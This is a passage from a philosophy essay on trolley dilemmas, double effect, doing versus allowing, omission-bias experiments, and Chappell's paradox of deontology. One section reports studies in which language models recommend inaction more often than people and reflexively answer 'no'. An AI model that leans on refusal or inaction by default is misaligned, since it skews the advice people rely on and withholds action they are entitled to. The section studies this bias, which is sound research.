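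In Nye's version, the benefits of an act count for less in its favor if they come at someone else's expense. Whether they do depends on how the benefits and the harm are connected, not on the agent's state of mind. Nye does not treat this connection as a further reason against the act, because that would have absurd results. Suppose you can save either two swimmers or one, and the one's organs will go to three hospital patients if he drowns. The good his organs would do adds little to the case for letting him drown, but it can't make it wrong to save the two.

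Nye suggests that a promise made under duress works similarly. The threat weakens the reason to keep the promise but does not give anyone a reason to break it. On the footbridge, the reason not to push the man is the ordinary one that he will die. Saving five people would normally outweigh that reason, but here it counts for much less because it is done by killing him.

Nye holds that the general reasons to help the five keep their full strength but do little to justify the push as a way of helping them. The onlookers can therefore coherently want the rescue and refuse the push.

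However, his version still needs a solution to the problem of closeness, because it must specify when a benefit comes at another person's expense. Nye says that the discount for serious harms must be massive, but he gives no precise figure. He also doubts the usual verdict on Switch, so his view supports only the familiar verdict against the push. If saving five people could justify killing one as a side effect, he argues, it would seem to justify driving over a person trapped on the road to reach five who are drowning, which he finds about as abhorrent as the push.

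### How people judge the cases

Many defenders of the doctrine argue that it fits what people already think. In the largest test, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. Visitors saw Switch, Loop and Footbridge in random order, each with pictures and a short text, and chose what a man in blue should do. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The ranking was the same in all 42 countries.

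The percentages are less reliable than the order. Participants found the website themselves, and of the roughly 20,000 who completed a survey about their background, three quarters were men and three quarters were younger than 32. Acceptance also varied considerably between countries. It was higher where people can easily form new relationships, perhaps because expressing an unpopular opinion is less risky there. Awad and colleagues think the shared order reflects basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they give no evidence for this.

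The differences in acceptance between the cases are hard to explain by the doctrine alone. The man's body stops the trolley in Loop just as it does in Footbridge, so if people cared only about means and side effects, most of the drop should come between Switch and Loop. But acceptance falls by 9 points there and by another 21 between Loop and Footbridge, where the man in blue has to push someone. A defender of the doctrine can reply that many people find it hard to tell whether the death in Loop is intended.

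A closer comparison uses two versions of the loop case, and nobody pushes anyone in either. In one, a boulder behind the man would stop the trolley by itself, so his death is a side effect. In the other, there is no boulder, and the trolley stops only because it hits him. In one early experiment, 72% of participants accepted turning the trolley when the boulder was there and 56% when it was not. Two later studies found no difference.

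*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) pooled 101 published and unpublished studies, with 24,058 participants, to try to resolve such conflicts. The studies compared judgments about what someone should do when a bad result was a means and when it was a side effect. People generally judged more harshly when the bad result was a means, but much of this effect depended on whether the agent made bodily contact with the victim. In studies where each participant rated both kinds of case on a scale, the average difference was 0.71 standard deviations with contact and 0.24 without. In studies where different people rated the two kinds, it was 0.99 with contact and 0.41 without.

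The effect without contact is small but real, and it appears even in stories about damaged property. Feltz and May therefore doubt the skeptical view that people react to violence at close quarters and that the doctrine describes nothing in ordinary thinking. They also consider that contact may only help people notice that someone is being used, without itself being a reason for their judgment, or that people may object mainly to the combination of contact and use. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), a study in 45 countries, found that personal force affected judgments in every cultural group it examined. The evidence that force and intention reinforce each other was clear in Western countries and inconclusive elsewhere.

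These results weaken the appeal to common sense more than they weaken the doctrine. Kamm thinks it just as wrong to topple the man by pressing a button as to push him by hand. If she is right, some of the horror at Footbridge is a response to something that doesn't matter morally. People's descriptions of what an agent intended are also poor evidence, because they partly depend on whether people approve of what the agent did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. The workman's death is a side effect, just as it is when someone turns the trolley to save five people, but many readers will want to say that it was intended only in the wildflower case.

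### Whose intention counts when votes are combined

An onlooker who votes yes in Voting Footbridge might say that she intended only to save the five, and that the robot was responsible for the push.

Thomson's treatment of a similar excuse suggests that this one fails. She imagines the man leaning on a low handrail, which an agent could wobble to make him fall. Wobbling a handrail doesn't wrong anyone, but Thomson counts as the agent's means everything he must do by wobbling it to get the trolley to hit the man instead of the five, and that includes toppling the man. A yes vote can save the five only by getting the robot to push, so if an onlooker knows this and votes yes to save them, her plan includes the push. If the motion passes by 60 votes to 3, her vote wasn't needed, which may affect how much blame she bears, but she still meant it to work through the push.

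Suppose instead that a pollster asks 63 onlookers only whether they would rather the five survived or the one, and says nothing about trolleys or robots. Sixty choose the five. None of the sixty intends anything for the man on the bridge, and adding their answers together doesn't create such an intention. If an official then reads the result and orders the push, he is the one who adopts a plan in which the trolley hits the man, and his plan fails the third condition of the doctrine. He can't defend it by saying the people polled were innocent, because they were innocent only in that they hadn't chosen the means.

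Bad motives among the voters matter just as little. Suppose people vote on whether to turn the trolley in Switch, and half the yes votes come from people who hate the man on the side track. If Kamm's murderous driver may turn the trolley, whoever carries out this vote may turn it too. In both elections, we can learn more about whether the act is permissible from the plan that someone carries out than from the voters' hopes or grudges.

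A doctrine based on actual intentions faces its hardest case when there is no official. Suppose the robot takes the poll result as its goal and works out that pushing the man will achieve it. If the robot has no intentions in the morally relevant sense, and its designer never thought of footbridges, then perhaps nobody has intended to involve the man in anything. A doctrine that condemns only intended harm would then not condemn the push. FitzPatrick's distinction could avoid this problem, since a doctrine about types of act doesn't require a guilty mind in each instance. Nye's version could avoid it too. He imagines a bystander who sees a man named Alastair creeping up to push the man off the bridge and could call out a warning. Nye thinks it would be wrong to keep quiet, and just as wrong if a humanoid robot or a moving steel rod took Alastair's place, because the five would still be saved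 at the man's expense, even if no one had planned it.

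## Harm by action and harm by omission

If the onlookers vote no, five people die whom they could have saved. Many psychologists would suspect them of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. Many philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so the refusal may be correct. The experiments show more precisely the judgments that both groups are trying to explain.

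### Vaccines, tennis and trains

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine deciding whether to vaccinate a child. In one version, described by Baron and Ritov (1994) in *Reference points and omission bias*, a flu epidemic gave the child a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. The vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill, and participants stated the highest death rate from the vaccine they would accept. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants answered well below 9, some of them zero, and the average limit in this group was about 5. A typical member of the group would therefore refuse a vaccine that killed 7 in 10,000, leaving the child in greater danger.

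Ritov and Baron also told some participants that the vaccine's deaths would fall within a particular risk group, and that no test could show whether the child belonged to it. This made participants more reluctant to vaccinate, even though the overall death rate stayed the same. Describing a risk group for deaths from the flu did not have this effect. It is hard to think of a moral principle that would support this pattern, because the extra information doesn't change the child's chances or what the parent would be doing.

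A year later, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, tested whether people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions even when the motive is the same. They paid 57 students to rate the characters in two stories and explain their ratings in writing. In one story, a club tennis player named John is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house dressing at the restaurant where they are eating contains it. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in others Lendl orders it and John keeps quiet. In the second story, a witness to a car accident protects a guilty neighbor either by lying to the police or by telling them nothing. John's silence was rated less immoral than his recommendation by 37 students, and the witness's silence was rated less immoral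 than the lie by 39. Only one student, in one story, rated silence as more immoral.

The students often said that John caused the stomach ache if he recommended the dressing but played a smaller part if he only kept quiet. They may instead have thought he wanted the harm more when he acted. To try to rule this out, the researchers ran a second experiment in which John is about to recommend the dressing and, in one ending, Lendl orders it first. Of the 33 participants who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still judged the recommendation worse, a much smaller share than in the first experiment, though the researchers had changed other details too.

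These stories are about blame, whereas the onlookers have to decide whether to permit something. Another of the experiments shows how much these two judgments can differ. A train is rolling toward some workmen, and a mechanic can switch it to another track where there are others. Of 32 participants, 21 thought it worse to switch the train from two men to three than to let it roll toward three. But very few thought the mechanic should leave it alone if switching would endanger two men instead of three. Nine participants ranked both kinds of switching below the corresponding inaction, but only two of them thought it better to leave three men at risk than to redirect the train toward two.

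The results were similar when participants imagined making a medical decision themselves. An infection carried a 20% risk of brain damage, and a treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Forty-eight people each rated treatment and inaction from the position of a doctor, a patient and a public health official. In 19 of the 144 comparisons, they favored inaction although it was more dangerous. When the researchers swapped the percentages, participants favored the more dangerous treatment in only 3 of 144 comparisons. One participant who preferred inaction explained that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". Participants were more willing to accept the greater risk when it came from inaction, but most would have authorized the treatment.

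### The size of the effect

Critics, especially Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb, have argued that the vaccine experiments exaggerate the bias. Naming the highest acceptable death rate is an odd task, and people may have fixed views about vaccines that have little to do with acting or not acting. The critics also doubted that the effect would persist if each person saw only one version of a story.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, tested that last doubt. They gave the tennis and accident stories to 313 Americans online, showing each participant only one ending per story. Participants still judged the harmful act more immoral than the harmful silence, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the accident story. But they also thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more, by 0.28 and 0.58 standard deviations.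 Some of the harsher judgment may therefore have been a reasonable guess about motives, since a person who lies to the police has usually tried harder to hurt someone than a person who stays silent.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) pooled 49 effects from 21 samples. The average difference between judgments of acts and omissions was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, so the typical effect could be slight or large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.45 means that a random person judging the act would be harsher than a random person judging the omission about 62% of the time. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, as the train and treatment results would suggest. Some tests indicated that journals had favored positive findings, but the effect remained after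 most corrections for this.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, sent surveys to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed omission bias in hypothetical choices were more likely to resist the vaccine. The bias may have kept them from vaccinating, but an existing distrust of vaccines may also have shaped their answers to the hypothetical questions.

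People may be less reluctant when they decide for others. Scientific American reports an online study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of causing death and a vaccine with a 5% chance of doing so. Those who played a parent, a doctor or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those who played the patient. The earlier treatment experiment found no reliable difference between these roles.

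### Doing and allowing

Calling the asymmetry a bias assumes that it has no good justification, but Foot thought it had one. In the 1967 article that discusses the trapped cavers, she argued that duties not to injure people are generally stricter than duties to help them. She thought that there was something wrong with people who let others starve in poor countries, but that it would be nonsense to equate this with sending them poisoned food.

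Quinn gave a reason for the difference in a companion to his 1989 article on double effect. He held that a person's body and life belong to him, so he is entitled to the main say over what others do to them. If people's claims to be saved were as strong as their claims not to be killed, anyone would be allowed to kill the man on the footbridge whenever enough others needed his death, and his wishes would count only as one more item in the total. He has the main say only if his claim against being killed is stronger than the claims of the five to be rescued. On this account, someone who refuses to authorize the push recognizes the man's right to decide about his own life.

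Jonathan Bennett begins his attack on the distinction between doing and allowing by asking what the difference is. Spranca and colleagues summarize his answer using their tennis story. John has only a few ways of recommending the dressing, but countless ways of failing to warn Lendl about it, including talking about the weather or looking at his shoes. Bennett accepts that this difference is real, but sees no reason why the number of movements that would have led to a harm should affect how wrong the agent's conduct is. He argues that other proposed differences, such as whether the agent moved at all, do not matter morally either.

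In one of Bennett's own cases, a man is in a sealed room full of metallic dust, which will settle and close an electric circuit if he keeps perfectly still. Suppose the circuit sets off a bomb. Almost any movement would prevent the explosion, so Bennett's criterion puts the man's stillness in the same category as pulling a trigger. Yet many people would say that he merely let the bomb go off.

Quinn's defenders can use the same case against Bennett. If Bennett's count gives the wrong answer about the dust, he may have shown only that his own definition misses the distinction people care about. Quinn's defenders might instead define doing harm as starting a harmful process or keeping it going, and allowing harm as not stopping one. Bennett would then ask why that difference matters, and they would have to return to Quinn's claim about who has a say over a person's life. A consequentialist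 can reject that claim because the five also lose their lives if nobody acts, and they care about their lives as much as the one cares about his.

### What the experiments can and cannot settle

The experiments cannot decide between Quinn and Bennett, because the researchers took a side before they began. Spranca and colleagues say that they assume, relying partly on Bennett, that acts and omissions in their cases do not differ morally, and that this assumption entitles them to speak of a bias. Baron and Ritov define a bias as a failure to make the decisions that best achieve people's goals about outcomes. But a person whose goals include not killing anyone may be achieving them when she refuses to push.

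The size of the effect would not settle the disagreement between Quinn and Bennett. If the average difference were two standard deviations, Quinn could say that people see the moral difference clearly, and Bennett could say that they are badly biased. If it were zero, Quinn could still argue that people ought to distinguish doing from allowing, much as one can argue that people ought to care more about strangers.

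The experiments can show which features of a case people respond to, and some of those features are hard to defend. In one story used by Spranca and colleagues, a cashier gives a customer $100 too much. Twelve of 27 participants thought it worse for the customer to pick the money up from the counter than to say nothing while the cashier credited it to the customer's account. If moving an arm can make that much difference, an onlooker has some reason to wonder whether she objects to the push for a similar reason. Other results fit Quinn's view better. In another story, a soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. Fourteen participants judged him more harshly for staying put when his body was blocking the antenna than for leaving the antenna alone when he found it pointing the wrong way. He does nothing in either version, but in the first his body helps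 keep the message out.

The vaccine case also differs from the footbridge case in a way that matters to Quinn, because nobody is using the child to save others. The child who risks dying of the vaccine is the same child it protects, and a parent normally has the authority to accept medical risks on a child's behalf. Someone can therefore agree with Quinn about the push and still think that a parent who rejects a vaccine with half the risk of the flu is making a mistake.

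A public program is less simple because it may kill children whom the flu would not have killed. Participants seem to have cared about this. Baron and Ritov report that the bias shrank sharply when people learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. They suggest that this information made it easier to see the deaths as one total. A defender of the distinction would say that participants objected to killing children who would otherwise have lived, and that the information removed their reason to object.

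### Two ways to poll people about a vaccine

KVNF (2015), a public radio station, gives a version of the vaccine story in which the flu kills 10 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children under three, while the vaccine prevents the flu completely but kills 5 in 10,000. Among a million children, that is 1,000 deaths without the vaccine and 500 with it. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults two questions:

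- Would you rather that 500 children died this winter, or 1,000?
- Should the health agency give all the children a vaccine that will kill about 500 of them, to prevent a flu that would kill about 1,000?

If 980 people chose the lower toll but only 620 said yes to the vaccine, a politician could quote the first figure as nearly unanimous support for vaccination. But the first question doesn't mention a vaccine, and people would presumably give the same answer if the only way to keep the toll at 500 were to kill 500 healthy children for their organs. If their answers authorized the vaccine, they would also authorize those killings.

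The second question names the act, so it asks for the right kind of approval, but omission bias may also affect the answers. The 360 missing votes could reflect distrust of the agency, a belief that it is wrong to kill some children to save others, or just a dislike of making something happen. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* points out the same weakness in trolley cases. Saving more people in these cases always requires an action, so a refusal may come from a moral rule against harm or from a general preference for doing nothing.

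The pollster can separate these to some extent by changing the default. He asks the same people to imagine that the agency has already scheduled the vaccinations, then asks whether it should cancel them. Suppose 150 say yes. Anyone who thinks the agency would wrong children by giving the vaccine should want it to cancel, because the agency would still be the one giving it. But 380 people were against starting the program, so at least 230 opposed both starting and cancelling it. Their answers followed the default rather than a view about the vaccine, unless they had a separate reason to object to cancelling.

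Even so, the pollster cannot count those 230 as having agreed, because even a mistaken refusal isn't permission. If they did refuse by mistake, the pollster has good reason to show them both of their answers and ask again.

Naming the act in every poll would not be enough either, because people also react to whether a question is worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments on positive and negative wordings of moral questions and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations when different people saw the different wordings. Correcting for publication bias reduced the estimate to 0.22.

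### Omission bias in language models

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared how several large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered similar questions. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, and the dilemmas included whether to allow assisted suicide and whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models usually recommended inaction, and did so more often than the people.

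A second study with 474 people found the same thing. It also found that most of the models, unlike the human participants, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Rewording a question so that "no" meant the opposite course could therefore reverse a model's advice. A third study, which used everyday problems from Reddit, also found both biases.

Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A version of Llama 3.1 without this training did not show them, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of individual answers, but Maier told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect these biases. Someone who reads one cautious answer may find it sensible, and would notice the problem only by comparing it with the model's answer to the reversed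 question.

A later test makes that comparison directly. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend will put it out of its misery if the driver says so. In the other, the friend is about to do it unless the driver objects. A model that says no to both questions lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. Saying yes to both counts as action bias. The results for five of the 13 models were:

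| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |

Among the other eight models, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma models. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones in the same family. The rate for Llama 3.1, for example, fell from 49% to 11% as model size increased.

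These rates overstate how often the models would show the bias in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher, because they expected hard cases to bring out the bias. For the five models in the table, the average rate was 16.6% on the chosen dilemmas and 7.5% on a random sample from the full set. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether these models are still more biased than people. Saying no twice is not always inconsistent, since a driver might reasonably refuse both to order the killing of the deer and to overrule a friend who has decided on it.

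GPT-4o had the lowest rate in the table, although Cheung and colleagues had found it more biased than people. The two studies used different dilemmas, and small details can matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Models from the same company can also differ widely. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever in the standard trolley case 41.5% of the time and never recommended pushing the man off the footbridge. The company's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, recommended the lever 99.2% of the time and the push 40.1% of the time.

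Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in eight of the models by changing their instructions. Telling the models to think step by step cut the average rate of omission bias from 30% to 14%, and telling them to state a moral principle first cut it to 21%. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best case against it raised the rate to 40%, perhaps because the models' later reasoning supported a hasty first "no". Thinking step by step made the models more consistent overall but raised the rate of action bias from 6% to 14%.

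## Hoping for a result while forbidding the act

Kieran Setiya argues in "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018) that, in general, if you should not harm one person in a way that will benefit others, you should not want other people to do it either. Chappell quotes and criticizes the claim in "Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology" (2017). If Setiya is right, an onlooker at Voting Footbridge who thinks the push is wrong should hope that the motion fails. She can still hope that the five survive, perhaps because the trolley derails, but not that the robot saves them by pushing the man.

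The five-step argument would then fail at premise 1. If Setiya is mistaken, an onlooker can want the push to happen while believing it is wrong, and the argument fails at premise 3.

Some deontologists rely on the connection Setiya describes. In *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, Segev cites a 2009 argument by Thomson. Thomson thought that if a constraint against intentional killing rules out an act, we should not want anyone to perform it. She also thought that in some cases of terminal illness we should want a person's suicide attempt to succeed, so she concluded that the constraint does not cover suicide.

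Some duties don't fit this pattern. A reader's comment on *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* describes a bodyguard who must protect his client from a small harm even when he could instead protect a bystander from a much larger one. The bodyguard might reasonably regret having this duty, and the bystander's friends might hope that he neglects it. Chappell replies that the bodyguard has a special obligation to one client, which is different from a constraint. His answer has some force in the footbridge case, where every onlooker owes it to the man not to push him and so can less easily treat his right as somebody else's concern.

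### Five murders and a sixth

Critics of constraints have traditionally asked why people who think killing is so terrible shouldn't kill once to prevent five killings. In *Preference and Prevention* (2022), Chappell presents what he calls a new paradox of deontology. He sets out the steps in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), where he grants for the sake of argument that one killing can be worse than five.

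Five people are each about to murder a different victim. A sixth person, whom Chappell calls Protagonist, may be able to stop them by killing someone else. Chappell compares four outcomes without assigning numbers to them, but the problem is easier to see if one ordinary murder counts as one unit of badness.

| Outcome | What Protagonist does | Badness if only the number of murders matters | Badness if everyone should want the constraint respected |
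|---|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person and so stops the five murders | 1 | More than 5 |
| Six Killings (Failed Prevention) | Kills one person for the same purpose but stops nobody | 6 | At most 6 |
| Six Killings | Kills one person for fun | 6 | 6 |

The last column comes from four claims:

1. Five Killings is preferable to One Killing to Prevent Five. This follows from the constraint together with Setiya's claim about what bystanders should want.
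2. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention. Protagonist kills the same person for the same reason in both, and the only difference is that five more people are murdered when he fails.
3. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings. The same six people die, and trying to save lives is not a worse motive than wanting some fun.
4. Five Killings is not vastly preferable to Six Killings, because they differ by only one murder.

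Chappell uses "vastly" to mean by more than the difference one ordinary murder makes. The first three claims imply that Five Killings is vastly preferable to Six Killings, which contradicts the fourth.

Someone can consistently rank Five Killings first, then successful prevention, then failed prevention, with Six Killings last or tied with failed prevention. But Five Killings and Six Killings differ in badness by only one murder. If their badness is 5 and 6 respectively, successful prevention must be above 5 and failed prevention at most 6. Stopping five murders then makes the outcome better by less than the badness of one murder. Chappell concludes that people who want everyone to respect the constraint cannot take killing as seriously as the constraint was meant to require.

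Setiya's defense concerns the order of events. He thinks that if people will die unless someone wrongly kills to save them, the situation is already as bad as one in which they will simply be killed. "Ethically speaking, the damage has been done," he writes, and killing an innocent stranger then makes things worse. He therefore accepts that even two ordinary murders are preferable to One Killing to Prevent Five.

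This explains the first claim but makes the second harder to accept. If the damage is already done, saving the five by killing someone repairs very little of it. Yet if someone saved them without harming anybody, everyone would call that an enormous improvement. A reader of Chappell's 2017 post adds a case in which two heavy men have heart attacks, fall onto the track and stop the killings. Most people would think two accidental deaths better than five murders. Setiya could treat accidents differently, but he would have to explain why an accident can repair damage that a killing cannot.

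Another reader objects to the second claim, arguing that Protagonist acts just as wrongly whether he succeeds or fails. Chappell replies that this may be true, but the claim is about which outcome to hope for. Two acts can be equally wrong even if one leaves five more people dead.

A more promising reply is to deny that the strengths of preferences add up along the chain. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, mentions Caspar Hare's suggestion that, when ranking two outcomes, we give special importance to the actions that make them differ. Five Killings and One Killing to Prevent Five differ because Protagonist kills in only one of them, so his killing counts heavily. He kills whether prevention succeeds or fails, so in comparing those two outcomes, the five other murders can count in full. Hare was not answering Chappell, but his suggestion would allow both preferences.

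The drawback is that no single number could represent how bad each outcome is. One Killing to Prevent Five would count as worse than five murders in one comparison and as far better than six murders in another. This may be tolerable when someone compares two certain outcomes, but it is more awkward when Protagonist has, say, a 60% chance of success, because a bystander then has to combine the comparisons somehow.

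### Robust and quiet deontology

Deontologists can also avoid the paradox by rejecting Setiya's claim. In Chappell's terms, robust deontology is the view that everyone should want everyone to respect constraints. Quiet deontology restricts only what each person does herself and gives her no reason to want others to respect constraints. A quiet deontologist won't push the man, but she hopes that someone else will. She ranks One Killing to Prevent Five well above Five Killings, so she can say that it matters a great deal whether the killing succeeds.

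Chappell reports in *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote* that almost every deontologist who commented on his paper took the quiet view. One journal rejected the paper as uninteresting because it considered the quiet view obvious. These experts saw nothing incoherent in hoping for an act they would forbid, though the referees and commenters on one paper are not a representative sample of the profession.

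Chappell finds this strange. If everyone rightly hopes that Protagonist will kill, he asks, why should Protagonist care more about avoiding wrongness than about doing what everyone has most moral reason to want? A quiet deontologist can reply that people are answerable for their choices in a way they are not for their wishes. The victim has a claim not to be killed by Protagonist, and other people's hopes do not cancel it. But the deontologist would still have to explain why that claim should not influence what other people hope for.

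Chappell then argues that quiet deontologists should abstain in Voting Footbridge. In his version, the onlookers are one utilitarian, who wants to maximize well-being, and several quiet deontologists. Each deontologist wants the five to survive and so wants the robot to push. Voting yes might make her complicit in the killing, while voting no would work against the result she hopes for. Since nobody has a general duty to vote, she should abstain. With four deontologists, the motion passes 1 to 0 if they all abstain but fails 4 to 1 if they all vote no.

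He draws a similar conclusion about public policy. He argues that quiet deontologists should stop campaigning against kidney markets, for example, or against trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They should also turn down seats on bioethics councils and recommend consequentialists instead. But these policies are very different from the footbridge case, because the kidney sellers and the volunteers have agreed to take part. A deontologist may not object to them at all. If she does, it may be because she doubts that the sellers consent freely, which is a reason to worry about their welfare as well as her own conduct.

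The argument for abstaining also assumes that a person avoids wrongdoing by staying silent. An onlooker who abstains so that the robot will push is counting on the trolley to hit the man, just as she would be by voting yes. If she objects to using people as means, it is not clear that she has avoided doing so. If she objects only to killing, she can say that she allowed a death but did not cause it, but she then has to defend the moral difference between doing and allowing harm.

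### Reasons to vote no

Dougherty offers deontologists a way to oppose the push that doesn't depend on who does the killing. In his main example, the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. Philosophers usually interpret the constraint against killing as requiring each person to ensure that *she* does not kill to prevent more killings by others. Dougherty instead proposes that each person should ensure that *no one* does. Under his rule, a bystander who could stop you from killing the third stranger ought to do so, and she ought to prefer that you refrain.

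On this view, an onlooker votes no for the same reason she would refuse to push the man herself. She objects just as much when others do the pushing, so nobody can accuse her of caring more about her moral record than about five lives. Dougherty also finds it attractive that everyone in a moral community would want the same thing. But because his theory specifies what bystanders should prefer, it is a form of robust deontology, and Chappell's paradox applies to it unless something like Hare's method works.

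A quiet deontologist might have a duty to vote no even if she wants the motion to pass. In the discussion of *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, one reader suggests a constraint against letting people die as a means. Suppose a doctor could easily save a patient but lets him die so that his organs can go to five others. Most people would find this seriously wrong, although the doctor has not killed anyone. An onlooker seems to be in a similar position if she could block the push by raising her hand but keeps it down so that the man's body will stop the trolley.

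Chappell accepts that a deontologist could say this. He thinks the two views would then differ in the attitudes people have. The quiet deontologist would be sorry she was close enough to have to help, while a robust deontologist who was too far away would wish she were closer. Voting against a motion while hoping to lose does sound odd, but lawyers sometimes do their best for clients they would like to see convicted.

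Segev finds it surprisingly hard to explain why anyone should prevent the push. He imagines that a second person could offer the would-be pusher a drink that would put him to sleep and make him forget about it. Intuitively, she should offer it. But standard constraints forbid doing harm, intending it or using people, and she can fail to interfere without doing any of these. Most deontologists also think that good results count in favor of an act when no constraint forbids it. Their theories therefore seem to imply that offering the drink would be wrong, because five people would die and only one would be saved.

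The puzzle has consequences for law. In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy so that they and a companion could eat him and survive. Segev argues that if there is no reason to prevent wrongs whose results are good on balance, then as far as prevention goes, the court should have allowed a defense of necessity. Only retribution would support the conviction. Someone who thinks the law should try to deter such killings has to reject the purely quiet view or believe that such killings usually do more harm than good.

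People's predictions are unreliable, which gives some support to the second option. Suppose a push always kills the man but only sometimes saves the five. On average, it saves more lives than it takes only if it works more than 20% of the time. If onlookers who feel certain are right in one case out of ten, ten such pushes would kill ten people and save five. A quiet deontologist who knows this should vote no in most real elections of this kind, and she has a good reason to teach other people to respect the constraint.

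But a consequentialist can give the same reason, and it does not apply to Voting Footbridge as Chappell describes it, where the push is sure to work. The reason supports a policy of refusing, but it does not show that anyone should hope for a refusal when the push really would save the five.

### Hope beforehand and gladness afterwards

Once the robot has pushed the man, even a robust deontologist can hope that the trolley stops, and Chappell's second claim depends on this. Wanting a wrong act to succeed once someone has done it is different from wanting someone to do it. For example, a person can hope that stolen medicine cures the thief's child without having hoped for the theft.

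Being glad of an act afterwards does not justify it either, as Harman argued with the case of the fourteen-year-old. Harman also discusses parents deciding whether to give their deaf infant cochlear implants. If they decide against it, they may come to love the person he grows into and reasonably be glad they left him as he was. The parents can be right in thinking "I'll be glad I did it", but that doesn't show that they should refuse the implants.

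Either result of the footbridge vote could lead to this kind of gladness. One of the onlookers might marry a survivor if the motion passes, or the man on the bridge if it fails. Either way, she could reasonably prefer what happened to the alternative. If that preference justified her vote, she would have been justified whichever way she voted.

Harman's argument does not settle the dispute between quiet and robust deontologists, because they disagree about what impartial strangers should hope for before anything happens. These strangers have no children or spouses among the people at risk. If they hope that the robot pushes, the likeliest explanation is that they care about five lives more than about one, and a robust deontologist has to say what is wrong with that preference. (The earlier case of the man in the locked clinic raises a different problem, since there the act may have produced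 the values behind his approval.)

### Building the act into the outcome

Some philosophers think the conflict between hoping for a result and forbidding the act comes from describing the result too briefly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains how they keep the consequentialist idea that the ranking of outcomes determines what people may do, but change the ranking until it matches another theory's verdicts. They treat an act's outcome as everything that would be true if someone performed it, including the act itself. "Five alive and one dead" becomes "five alive because the robot pushed a man to his death", which they can rank below "five dead".

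If they are right, the onlooker who wants the five saved but rejects the push has ranked an incomplete description of the outcome. Once she ranks the full outcome, including the push, her preference and her moral judgment agree. Preference would still differ from permission, though. A woman might prefer that her neighbor take her ladder without asking rather than let his roof leak all night, but unless she tells him to go ahead, he is taking it without her permission.

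Nor is it easy to build the ranking. It isn't enough to say that each killing is bad, because two killings would then be worse than one. Calling the preventive killing worse than the two it prevents leads to trouble in a case that the philosopher Mark Schroeder described in 2006. Hans, Franz and Jens can each kill someone to prevent the other two from killing. The constraint forbids Hans to do so, so the outcome in which Franz and Jens kill must be better than the one in which only Hans does. It must likewise be better for Hans and Jens to kill than for Franz alone to do so. If a killing also makes an outcome worse when it is simply added, the ranking goes in a circle, where ">" means "is better than":

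Franz and Jens kill > only Hans kills > Hans and Jens kill > only Franz kills > Franz and Jens kill.

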